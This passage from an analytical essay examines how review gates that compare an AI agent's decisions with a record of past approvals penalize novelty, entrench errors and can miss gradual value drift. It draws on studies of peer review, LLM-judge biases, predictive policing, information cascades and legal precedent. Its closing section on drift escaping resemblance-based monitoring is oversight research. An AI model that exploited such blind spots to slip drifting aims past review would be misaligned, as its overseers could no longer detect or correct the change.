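The estimate depends heavily on the controls. The raw correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, which would be a difference of about a quarter of a point between the least and most novel proposals. The controls may have revealed an effect that other differences were hiding. But the 689 scores cover at most 72 proposals, and all scores for the same proposal share one novelty value, so they provide less information than 689 independent scores would.

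A bigger problem is that nobody knew the proposals' true merit. Boudreau and colleagues think that evaluators misunderstood very novel ideas because they judged them by what they already knew. They argue that if novel proposals were just harder to judge, or riskier, their scores would have varied more, but they didn't. This argument isn't decisive, since evaluators could all notice the same risk and deduct about the same amount for it. Boudreau and colleagues accept that very novel proposals may really have worse prospects on average.

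They also found that evaluators whose own field was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose field was most distant, perhaps because experts notice more flaws. But evaluators close to the subject treated novelty about the same as everyone else did. A lender who knows fishing would therefore probably examine the oyster farmer's application more closely, but may not judge what is new about it any more fairly.

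### What reviewers could do about it

Averaging over more reviewers removes random errors but not a shared bias. Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching evaluators about their own limits and showing them a measure of each proposal's novelty. A bank could use its resemblance score this way. The gate would show the loan officer a note that the bank has seen few cases like the oyster loan and that reviewers tend to score such cases low, instead of deducting confidence. But if the low scores are deserved, this note would make the officer's judgment worse.

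Evaluators could also pay attention to disagreement among reviewers. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers to choose between projects to fund and found that they tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed more. Funding agencies usually go by the average score. Carson and colleagues estimate that following the researchers' preference instead would change 10% of marginal funding decisions. A bank could ask two officers to review each unusual loan and look again at any that one of them strongly supports.

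Using reviewers' disagreement to find novel work wouldn't help if reviewers all dislike the same unusual cases. Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about the most novel proposals than about the others, so disagreement wouldn't have identified the novel work in their competition. The researchers' preference for disputed projects also isn't evidence that those projects turn out better.

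### Which grants get renewed

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, awards grants for a few years at a time, after which the researcher can apply for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 of these grant cycles from 1980 to 2015, of which 45.2% ended in renewal. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced, and compared renewal rates for the riskiest and safest tenths of grants. The relative figures in the table compare each gap with the renewal rate of grants in the middle of the range.

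| Measure | What makes a grant count as risky | Gap in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | a wide gap between its most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | a paper that later work cites without citing that paper's own sources | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | keyword pairs new to the researcher's own work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Standing out | keyword pairs that no other funded researcher in the same area is using | 4.0 | 9.5% |

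Pivoting and standing out are the closest to what a novelty penalty measures. Pivoting is measured against a researcher's own past work, much as Adjudon's software compares an agent's decision with its own record, while standing out is measured against the work of peers. Researchers who won their original grant on the basis of a proposed change of direction still had lower renewal rates after making the change.

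Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty separately, as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the medical literature within the previous three years. Novelty by this measure was associated with higher renewal rates, about as strongly as risk was with lower ones. So it matters which record a decision is compared with. The oyster loan is new to a bank that has lent only to cafés and shops, but a lender on the coast may have made hundreds like it. A low resemblance score based on one bank's record may mainly reflect that bank's experience.

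The novelty result seems to contradict the medical school experiment, which used a similar measure. But the evaluators in that experiment read short proposals for work that nobody had done yet, while the NIH reviewers were judging renewals and could see published results. Reviewers may be wary of new ideas but impressed by new findings. The NIH grants had also already won one round of funding, which may have weeded out many of the strangest ideas. Keyword pairs up to three years old may also include topics that had become fashionable.

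These are correlations, and a grant could also go unrenewed because the researcher didn't apply. Azoulay and Greenblatt expect most researchers to apply, since laboratories depend on the money. They had to leave out grants that produced no papers, so the comparison provides little evidence about risks that failed completely.

### Whether the bar was too high

A lower renewal rate for risky grants isn't a mistake if risky grants achieve less. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore looked at what happened after renewal. If reviewers hold all grants to the same standard, risky grants that barely win renewal should do about as well afterwards as safe grants that barely do. If the risky ones do better, reviewers must have demanded more of them, and the NIH could have gained by renewing a few more risky grants in place of the weakest safe ones. The economist Gary Becker used this kind of reasoning to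 study discrimination.

Azoulay and Greenblatt measured success by how often patents cited the papers from renewed grants. Riskier grants drew more patent citations on all four measures of risk. When they controlled for what a grant had produced before renewal, the relationship reversed for the measure based on extreme outcomes but not for the other three.

The reasoning applies to grants that only just passed, but the data are averages over all renewed grants. Suppose a bank approves any loan with at least an 80% chance of repayment. Half of its approved ordinary loans have an 80% chance and half have 90%, for an average of 85%. Half of its approved unusual loans also have an 80% chance, but the other half have 98%, for an average of 89%. The unusual loans do better on average even though the bank set the same bar for both. Risky research may also lead to more patents without being better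 in other respects. The patent result therefore makes it more likely that the bar was too high but doesn't establish it.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also argue that the fall in renewal should be less steep in more novel areas of research, because a funder has more to learn from a risky project where little is known. They found the opposite for pivoting and standing out, and no clear difference for the other two measures. Their argument holds only if the funder sees the results and acts on them, as with trying a loan type that has few past cases.

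A success can also be worth far more in research than in lending. One major discovery can make up for a great many failed projects, so a funder may do well to support work that usually fails. A bank gets at most repayment with interest from a loan, so it may be right to be as cautious about risky loans as the NIH is about risky grants, even if the NIH is too cautious.

### Language models that favour predictable text

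At a busy gate the reviewer may be another language model, and a model has its own kind of familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. (Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Its average surprise at a text of T words is

surprise = −(1/T) × Σ log p(word | earlier words)

and perplexity is the exponential of this number. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, and if it gave every word 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity means that the text is close to what the model would expect.

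Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models judge pairs of replies from a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person had already compared two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

To find out why, Wataoka and colleagues compared the judges' choices with the perplexity of the replies. Four of the six models in the main comparison favoured predictable replies more strongly than people did, as did several Llama models tested separately. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the reply. Models may therefore favour their own replies because those replies are more predictable to them. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, so its preference for its own replies may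 have another cause. All these judges are now several generations old.

Comparing models with people helps to separate bias from merit. If predictable replies are better, people should favour them too, and only the models' extra preference suggests bias. But this treats people's choices as correct, so it understates the bias if people also favour familiar text beyond its merit.

### Typicality bias in human ratings

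Some evidence suggests that evaluators mark down good work for being unusual. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, report a 2025 finding by Zhang and co-authors that human raters tend to prefer replies to which a language model assigns higher probability, even when the replies are matched for correctness. Zhang and co-authors call this typicality bias. It matters because developers use such ratings to train models.

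Skobelev and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under this kind of training when it includes KL regularization, the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the regularization, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose raters reward quality but also add a bonus of α × log(starting probability) for typical replies. Substituting this into the formula gives

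trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If the starting model would give two equally good replies 80% and 20% of the time, training without typicality bias leaves that split alone. With the bias, if α equals β, the exponent is 2, so the ratio between them goes from 4:1 to 16:1, and the less typical reply falls from 20% to about 6%. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the raters do prefer typical replies and the training has learned that preference correctly.

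An agent trained this way would propose good unusual actions less often. If the gate's reviewer is a model with the same training, it may also be less likely to approve the ones the agent still proposes.

The loss of variety is at least partly reversible. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models further on people's answers to public surveys. Before this training, three of the four repeated themselves too much, with two answers from the same model typically matching 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. A bank could try something similar with its own loan files, but this would bring back only the variety in those files. If its officers never made a harvest loan, the agent wouldn't learn from the files to offer one.

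### Whether training gives judges a taste for the predictable

If training makes models write more predictably, it might also make them prefer predictable writing when they judge. In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and they calculated how its choice depended on the difference in predictability between the two stories, holding length fixed.

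The trained models wrote more predictable stories. Surprise per token, measured with a model from the other family, was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for the trained OLMo-2 stories than for stories from the untrained versions, and 24% to 25% lower for the trained Zephyr stories. But the judges' preferences about which story was better barely changed. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point on an average pair, though the data are consistent with increases of up to about 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

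Wataoka and colleagues compared models with people, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compared trained models with their own untrained versions. A model that favoured predictable text all along would show no change in the second comparison, so its result doesn't refute the first. The untrained OLMo-2 judge did favour predictable stories slightly, by two or three points on an average pair, while the untrained Zephyr judge showed no clear preference. On this evidence, model reviewers' preference for familiar work is small and doesn't come mainly from the later stages of training, but the evidence comes from two small models judging short stories and may not hold for large models judging loans.

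Training caused a different problem when the judges assessed creativity. Nik Khah and Bahreini also gave them pairs in which one story was a copy of the other with its words in random order. Every judge usually chose the real story when asked which was *better*, but every trained judge failed when asked which was *more creative*. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and may have treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". A company that wants its model reviewer to be fair to new ideas should therefore be careful about asking it to reward novelty. Asking whether the action is right would be safer, as would testing the reviewer on some decisions that are unusual and plainly wrong.

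### Evidence that unusual work is often worse

Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, and they couldn't do it reliably. Asking a model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Making its choice of words more random did, but some of the stories fell apart. In one, a river appears on a map, and the next line is a question about how the river can be missing from it. They also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability.

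Raters scored eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The raters preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. But median coherence was about the same, at 4 for the less predictable stories and 3.75 for the others, and one less predictable story scored 4.5 and easily beat the other story in its pair. In this very small sample, the less predictable stories were more often incoherent, but a typical one was as coherent as a typical predictable story.

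If unusual agent decisions follow the same pattern, marking them all down is a crude remedy. The worst stories contradicted themselves, and a reviewer can check for contradictions directly. The source of the novelty also matters. Random word choice makes a story unpredictable for no reason, whereas the oyster loan is unusual because the applicant is. An agent that picked an odd repayment plan by chance deserves more suspicion than one that fitted a plan to unusual accounts.

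More direct evidence about agents comes from Geneva. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, studied a project in which AI agents write complete economics papers, which then compete in a tournament against one another and against papers by people. Zampa measured how well the existing literature supported each paper, using embeddings of about 1.67 million economics abstracts. For each paper, the method finds the 100 most similar abstracts by cosine similarity s and averages

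exp((s − 1) / τ)

where τ controls how quickly an abstract's contribution falls as it becomes less similar. With τ at 0.1, an identical abstract counts as 1, one with a similarity of 0.9 counts as 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.6 counts as only 0.02. This is a resemblance score, based on the 100 nearest cases instead of the single nearest or the whole record.

AI-written papers in well-studied areas did better. An increase of one standard deviation in literature support went with a chess-style Elo rating 45 points higher, which on the usual scale turns an even contest into a 56% chance of winning. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 83 points, but the relationship stayed positive for every value of τ that Zampa tried. For the 41 papers by people, the estimate was only 11 points, with an interval from −34 to 56.

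Zampa suggests that the agents do better work where they can follow patterns common in their training data. That would justify some novelty penalty, since the agents would be less reliable in unfamiliar areas. But the judge was also a language model, so it may have favoured familiar papers. Its instructions were to reward novel questions that challenge conventional wisdom, which makes a simple bias against novelty less likely but doesn't rule out an unintended one.

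The weaker relationship among human papers suggests that the agents are the cause, because a biased judge should have marked down unusual human papers too. But with so few human papers, the interval easily includes the 45 points found for AI papers. Zampa also found that the two relationships differed significantly on a more cautious rating but not on Elo.

Even if the whole effect is real, it is modest. A paper one standard deviation less familiar than an otherwise equal one would win about 44% of the time, so unfamiliarity is a reason to check a paper but a poor reason to reject it. A large fixed deduction for novelty, or a rule that rejects any decision without precedent, would need much stronger evidence.

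### Where correctness can be checked directly

In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes avoid judging by familiarity altogether. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Computer scientists generally take "NP-hard" to mean that no fast method can do this in every case.

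Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward proving the conjecture for many years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reaction, that the proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". The proof mentioned a lot of earlier research without explaining its relevance, and much of it was unclear to her or didn't make sense. When Aaronson wrote, the day after the release, hardly anyone understood any of the new proofs.

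A reviewer judging by resemblance would have given this proof a very low score, and would usually be right to do so, since most strange-looking proofs of famous conjectures are wrong and experts don't have time to read them all. But OpenAI also published a version for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the definitions and the steps before it. This check doesn't depend on how strange the proof looks, so once the proof passes, it no longer matters how often similar-looking proofs are wrong.

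People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture they meant, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. OpenAI provided Lean versions for only some of the results. For the rest, mathematicians must read the argument themselves, and an unfamiliar style slows them down and makes mistakes easier to miss.

Few agent decisions can be checked this way. The check needs an exact definition of a right answer, and all the information it uses must be available before the action takes effect. Software comes fairly close because we can run an agent's code against tests, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. For the oyster loan, a program can confirm that the repayments add up, that the amount is within the bank's limits and that the account belongs to the farmer. A novelty penalty adds nothing to those checks. But no program can confirm in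 advance that she will repay the loan, which is what the bank most needs to know.

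## How a record of approved decisions preserves its errors

When nobody can check a decision in advance, a bank has little except its record to judge it by. The bank's gate compares each new decision with that record and also partly determines what enters it, since the decisions that go ahead are added. A mistake in the record becomes entrenched because decisions that repeat it score well and add more copies of it, while decisions that correct it score badly and may never be added.

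Adjudon's confidence score has this loop because its record consists of approved decisions. The company says the score becomes more accurate as the record grows, without any retraining. On the same page, it calls the stored decisions "successful" and says their outcomes are known. But approval comes before any outcome, so a growing record makes the score more accurate only if the approved decisions are mostly right.

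### A model of the loop

Suppose the bank has always declined businesses that earn most of their income in one season, even though it should lend to those with sound accounts. The agent correctly decides to lend to 90% of these sound seasonal businesses and declines the rest. Its declines match the record and pass automatically, while its loans look unusual and go to reviewers, who approve a share s of them.

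Out of 100 applications, the agent proposes 90 loans and 10 declines. All 10 declines enter the record, along with the loans that reviewers approve. If the bank doesn't store rejected proposals, the share of new entries that are right is

0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1)

If reviewers approve 5% of the loans, the record gains 4.5 correct entries and 10 wrong ones. Only 31% of the new entries are correct, although the agent was right 90% of the time. Correct entries outnumber wrong ones only if reviewers approve more than 1/9 of the loans, or about 11%.

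Many reviewers would reject the proposal and also decline the applicant, and the bank would store the decline as its final decision. All 100 decisions then enter the record, so the share of right entries falls to 0.9s, and most new entries are right only if s is above 5/9, or about 56%.

| Correct loans that reviewers approve | New entries right if the bank drops rejected proposals | New entries right if it stores a decline instead |
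|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 64% | 18% |
| 50% | 82% | 45% |
| 90% | 89% | 81% |

Old wrong entries slow recovery. Suppose the record starts with 100 wrong declines and the bank discards rejected proposals. Without a gate, right entries would outnumber wrong ones after 125 applications. If reviewers approve 20% of the correct loans, this takes 1,250 applications. If they approve only 5%, right entries never catch up, because every batch adds more wrong entries than right ones.

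The record may also influence reviewers, in which case the way the bank stores rejected proposals can determine whether the mistake shrinks or grows. Suppose reviewers' chance of approving a seasonal loan equals the share of past seasonal applicants who got one, which is 10%. If the bank drops rejected proposals, 47% of the new entries are right and the record improves. If it stores declines in their place, only 9% are right and the record slowly gets worse.

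All of this assumes that a loan keeps looking unusual as long as most past decisions on similar applicants were declines. If the gate checks only the closest stored decision, a single approved seasonal loan may make the next one look familiar. With reviewers approving 5% of the correct loans, the first approval would come after about 22 applications on average, and most of the agent's later loans would then pass. This would correct an old mistake quickly, but if a reviewer mistakenly approved one bad loan, similar bad loans would start passing just as quickly.

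The same loop protects a record that is right. Suppose the usual answer is correct for some other kind of applicant and the agent is still right 90% of the time, so that its 10 unusual proposals are the wrong ones. If reviewers approve 5% of those and replace the rest with the usual answer, 99.5% of the final decisions are right. Now let e be the share of all the bank's cases in which the usual answer is wrong. With declines replacing rejected loans, the percentage of right decisions is

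99.5 − 95e

compared with 90 if the agent acts alone. The gate comes out ahead as long as e is below 0.10, which is the agent's own error rate. So a bank whose past practice is wrong less often than its agent gains overall from making the agent conform. But the errors that remain fall on the same kind of applicant every time, and the oyster farmer gets no benefit from the bank's better average.

The model simplifies by allowing only two answers, so every departure from a wrong usual answer is right, whereas a real agent can replace one wrong answer with another. It also keeps the agent's accuracy fixed. If the bank retrained its agent on the record, the agent would probably propose fewer seasonal loans, and reviewers would have fewer chances to approve one.

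### Applicants whose outcome nobody sees

The model also assumes that nobody learns how decisions turn out. If the bank habitually lent to businesses that fail, defaults would eventually expose the mistake. Habitually declining good applicants produces no such evidence, because the bank never finds out whether a business it turned away would have repaid.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system "were collected under the very decision system we seek to improve". Suppose reviewers approve 5 of 100 seasonal loan applications and all 5 borrowers repay. The other 95 applicants might not have repaid, since the reviewers presumably picked the strongest ones. If 2 of the 5 default, the bank may conclude that it was right to be strict, although two defaults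 in five loans is very weak evidence.

Differences between reviewers can provide some of the missing information. Suppose a bank assigns applications at random to two officers. The strict one approves 5 in every 100, and all 5 repay. The lenient one approves 30, and 27 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, then 22 of the additional 25 borrowers repaid, or 88%. The bank now knows something about applicants the strict officer would decline, but nothing about the 70 both would decline. If the gate blocks unusual loans before any officer sees them, the bank can't make even this comparison for those loans.

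### A feedback loop in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Officers find crimes only in the places they visit, and the software then treats those crimes as new evidence about where officers should go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls.

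Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. An area with more balls gets more visits, and those visits add more balls.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the proportions settle at a random level that depends on the urn's starting balls. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so the software doesn't reliably settle on an equal split. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the right share of patrols for B is about 52%, but the software ends up sending all of them there. B's slightly higher rate leads to more visits, and officers then find more crimes there, which leads to still more visits.

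Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with historical crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of actual drug use there. One simulation divided patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, and the area with the most incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols. Another simulation paired that same area with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents, and the area with the most incidents should have received 61.0%. It ended up with 100% in both simulations.

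Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer went. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the first area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. This is much closer but still wrong, even on the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

These are simulations, so they don't measure what any police force did. They are useful because every ball in the model stands for a real crime, so the bias comes entirely from where the officer looks. A record of approvals is less reliable because it includes wrong declines as well as right ones. Reviewers who examine a case for themselves serve the same purpose as the residents' reports, provided they don't simply follow the resemblance score.

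Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by discarding crimes in proportion to how often officers visit. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the software drops 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With this change, the Oakland simulations appeared to settle at the right shares. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program, predictions had varied wildly between runs. The correction kept them around the right level, though still with a lot of noise.

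### Whether courts get stuck

Groups of people can also preserve a mistake by consulting past decisions. Economists have studied this for thirty years as "information cascades", and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the results. In the basic model, people decide the same question one after another, and each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people decided, but not their evidence.

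Suppose judges decide the same question in turn, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them, and each judge's own evidence points the right way 70% of the time. The first judge follows her evidence. If the second agrees with her, the third has two decisions on one side and at most her own evidence on the other, so she sensibly follows them whatever her evidence suggests. Her decision therefore gives the fourth judge no new information, so the fourth and every later judge are in the same position and give the same answer.

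With these numbers, the judges settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. A judge working alone is wrong 30% of the time, so following precedent helps. But the error rate stays at 16% in a cascade, whereas judges who shared their evidence would become almost certain of the right answer. Even when private evidence is very weak, fewer than four judges on average act on their own evidence before a cascade starts.

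Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, apply this idea to American appeals courts, which don't bind one another but often find one another's decisions persuasive. In their example, six appeals courts upheld a provision that the Supreme Court then found unconstitutional. They argue that a shared mistake may last because review is rare when the lower courts agree. A novelty penalty similarly sends reviewers the decisions that conflict with the record, so they rarely see a mistake that the agent and the record share.

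Cascades may be rarer in court than the basic model predicts. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues report that Talley, in *Precedential Cascades*, considers the necessary conditions very restrictive, partly because judges explain their evidence in written opinions. They reply that busy courts may pay more attention to the result than to the details. A small piece of new public information can also end a cascade, because everyone in it knows that it may rest on only a few people's evidence. In laboratory experiments by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, described in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, cascades soon collapsed and re-formed, and those that reversed usually went from the wrong answer to the right one.

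An agent's record lacks most of these protections. Adjudon's store holds vectors, which don't explain why anyone approved a decision. People in a cascade can see that it rests on little evidence, but a gate that averages over stored decisions gives the thousandth copy of a decision as much weight as the first. People in experiments sometimes go against the crowd, and later participants can learn from that, whereas software applies the same rule every time.

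Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* offers a broader theory of why early decisions persist. A process is path-dependent if its result depends on the steps that led to it. Each legal decision makes a similar one more likely, old rules limit which new ones can develop, and the order in which questions reach a court affects how it answers them. Hathaway recommends relaxing the duty to follow precedent where these effects are likely to be especially harmful. For the bank, this would mean a smaller novelty penalty in areas where its early decisions were few or careless.

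### When distinguishing improves the law

The most detailed counterargument is Gennaioli and Shleifer's *The Evolution of Common Law* (2006). They consider judges who can't discard a precedent but can distinguish it by introducing a new relevant fact, and find that the law improves on average even if every judge is biased.

Their example is a dog that bites someone. Let a be the dog's aggressiveness and d how crowded the place was, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The owner should be liable if a + d is at least 1. In the first case, only the dog's aggressiveness comes up, so the judge can only set a cut-off on a. With the cut-off at 0.5, the rule is wrong in 25% of cases, such as a gentle dog loose in a playground or a fierce one in an empty forest.

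A later judge has to accept that cut-off but can add location. An unbiased judge who thinks both kinds of error equally bad would hold owners of gentle dogs liable where d is above 0.75, and owners of fierce dogs where d is above 0.25. The error rate falls to 12.5%. A judge who strongly favours dog owners would never hold owners of gentle dogs liable, and would hold owners of fierce dogs liable only where d is above 0.5. The error rate then stays at 25%, but every error now favours the owner.

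A single change can therefore make the law worse. Over many possible sequences of judges, though, those who favour owners and those who favour victims offset one another, while the new fact still makes the rule more precise. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo theorem, after a judge who wrote that the eccentricities of judges balance one another. It requires that distinguishing a case takes the judge little effort, that the new fact matters, and that judges dislike errors even when the errors favour their own side. The law reaches the best possible rule only under much stricter conditions, with all the judges unbiased and the two kinds of error equally harmful.

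Disagreement among judges is useful in this model because changing a precedent takes work, and a judge who mostly agrees with a precedent leaves it alone. If all judges think alike and the work is considerable, the law stays as the first judge set it.

An agent's record meets few of these conditions. The agent may notice a new fact that matters, such as the oyster farmer's ten years of accounts, and it may be trying to avoid errors. But the resemblance score doesn't account for the fact, so the agent can't use it to justify an exception. Departing from the record is also harder than following it, because the decision has to get through review. The bank uses one agent, or many copies of the same model, so its biases repeat instead of cancelling out. When a court distinguishes a case, it changes the rule for later cases, while an approved exception at the bank may be only one vector among thousands.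 A bank could meet more of the conditions if it used reviewers with different backgrounds and stored the reason for each exception in a form that later decisions could apply.

Evidence from real courts doesn't clearly favour either theory. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, by Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, examines 465 state appeals decisions on construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. All of them concerned the economic loss rule, which limits when people can sue for purely financial harm outside a contract. Over those 35 years the law didn't settle, and it developed differently in different states. This counts against both the idea that law progresses steadily toward one efficient rule and the idea that early decisions fix the result.

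### The lock-in hypothesis for language models

A similar loop may connect language models with the people who use them. Models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from what those people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop can lock a population into false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, people try to estimate some quantity. Each makes their own noisy observations and also consults an AI, which combines everyone's opinions. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's answer. One trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old opinion by

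(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is below 1, old opinions fade, new observations accumulate, and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, old opinions gain weight each time they circulate, new observations can't outweigh them, and the group becomes confident of a wrong value. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. In numerical simulations, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

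Qiu and colleagues then had a language model play 100 people discussing a political or social question, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, every simulated person consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, then revised their own. On all four questions, opinions started out varied and ended up close together near one end of the scale. The instructions described the authority as an expert and specified how much the simulated people should trust it, so some convergence was to be expected. The experiment shows a loss of variety, but it can't show that the group settled on something false, because the questions were matters of opinion.

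Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 ChatGPT conversations and measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active individual users, all six versions of the analysis found an effect in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary, since something else may have changed at the same time as the models.

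The mathematical model explains how a bank could overcount the evidence in its own record. If 500 declines passed only because they resembled an earlier decline, the record contains a single judgment that seasonal businesses are bad risks, counted 501 times. A bank could avoid this by noting which decisions somebody examined independently and counting only those as precedents.

### Changing what enters the record

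Letting old entries fade is an easy change, but it helps only when new entries are better than old ones. In the seasonal-loan model, fading would eventually remove the original declines. But if reviewers still approve only 5% of the correct loans and the bank drops the rest, 31% of new entries are right, and the record settles at that level. In the Oakland urn simulations, each ball had a 1% chance of being removed after every round, and all patrols still ended up in one area. Fading also makes the record follow the agent's recent decisions, which can hide a gradual change in the agent's values.

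Storing outcomes instead of approvals corrects more errors, because a loan that defaults stops counting as a good precedent. But a single outcome is a poor guide. If a type of loan is worth making at an 80% chance of repayment, one in five will still default, so the bank should compare success rates across groups of similar loans. Outcomes also can't correct a habit of declining loans, because a declined loan has no outcome. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case where everyone can see all past results, yet people settle on an option worth 1 because nobody tries another worth 2.

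The bank could also keep rejected proposals, along with any reviewer's written dissent. In the model, reviewers who approve 5% of the correct loans turn down about 86 loans in every 100 applications. If the bank discards those proposals, nobody will notice that its agent and its reviewers disagree about nearly every seasonal business. The credit committee can't tell from the disagreement which side is right, but it can see which decisions to examine.

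With the rejected proposals, the bank can also borrow the correction from predictive policing. If reviewers approve 1 in 20 unusual loans, the bank can count each approved one 20 times. The 4.5 loans then count as 90, against 10 declines, and the record is 90% right again. But this only restores the agent's original mix of proposals, so if the agent was wrong 90% of the time, the record would be too. The correction works in policing because each ball stands for a crime that an officer found, so the bank would need to combine the weights with loan outcomes. The correction also fails if reviewers never approve an unusual loan, because the bank then has none to count.

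A small random trial would supply those outcomes. The bank could approve 5% of unusual loans at random, regardless of resemblance, and limit the trial to small amounts it can afford to lose. If reviewers approve no others, the trial adds 4.5 loans to every 10 declines, so storing the approvals alone leaves the record 31% right, as before. The trial helps by showing whether the loans are repaid. Because the bank picks them at random, their repayment rate is a fair estimate for all the unusual loans the agent proposes within the same limits. Trials make little sense where a mistake could do serious or permanent harm, as with a prescription or a message to the police.

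Some reviewers could also decide without seeing the resemblance score or earlier decisions. In the example of the judges, a cascade reaches the right answer about 84% of the time, but if the first 11 judges decide separately, their majority is right about 92% of the time. The drawback is that in those early cases each judge is right only 70% of the time. A bank could limit the harm by having officers judge a random sample of cases blind, then comparing their judgments with the usual decisions before acting. The sample should include ordinary cases as well as unusual ones, because the ordinary ones contain the mistakes that the gate never flags.

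Letting the credit committee overrule past decisions is the fastest remedy in the model, because it can remove all 100 wrong declines at once. But *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005), an earlier version of their work, found that when judges with different biases can replace one another's rules outright, the law may swing between extremes. The bank could guard against this by requiring the committee to give reasons and to overrule only part of a precedent where that is enough. For example, it could stop using the old declines for applicants with ten years of sound accounts and keep them for everyone else.

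If 500 later declines passed because they resembled the original decision, overruling only the original will leave the next seasonal loan looking as unusual as before. The bank therefore needs to store, with each automatic approval, which past decisions gave it its high score. When the committee overrules one of those decisions, it can then find the approvals that depended on it.

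## How comparison with past practice can miss a change in values

A bank that keeps adding recent decisions to its record and lets old ones fade will stop penalizing good practices soon after it adopts them, along with anything else its agent has slowly started to do, wanted or not. Value drift, the gradual change in an agent's aims, can go unnoticed this way because each decision may closely resemble the ones just before it.

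### Drift, revision and a changed world

Suppose the bank's agent used to favour loans that borrowers could comfortably repay and now favours loans that earn large fees. The agent has drifted if nobody at the bank decided on this. A change ordered by the credit committee would be a legitimate revision, even if the policy were bad.

The agent's values can also stay the same while the world changes. If interest rates double, a loan that was comfortable for a café may take most of its profit. An agent that still wants borrowers to be able to repay will start offering smaller loans, which look unusual. If an agent keeps approving the old amounts, it will get excellent resemblance scores even though its loans no longer serve the bank's purpose.

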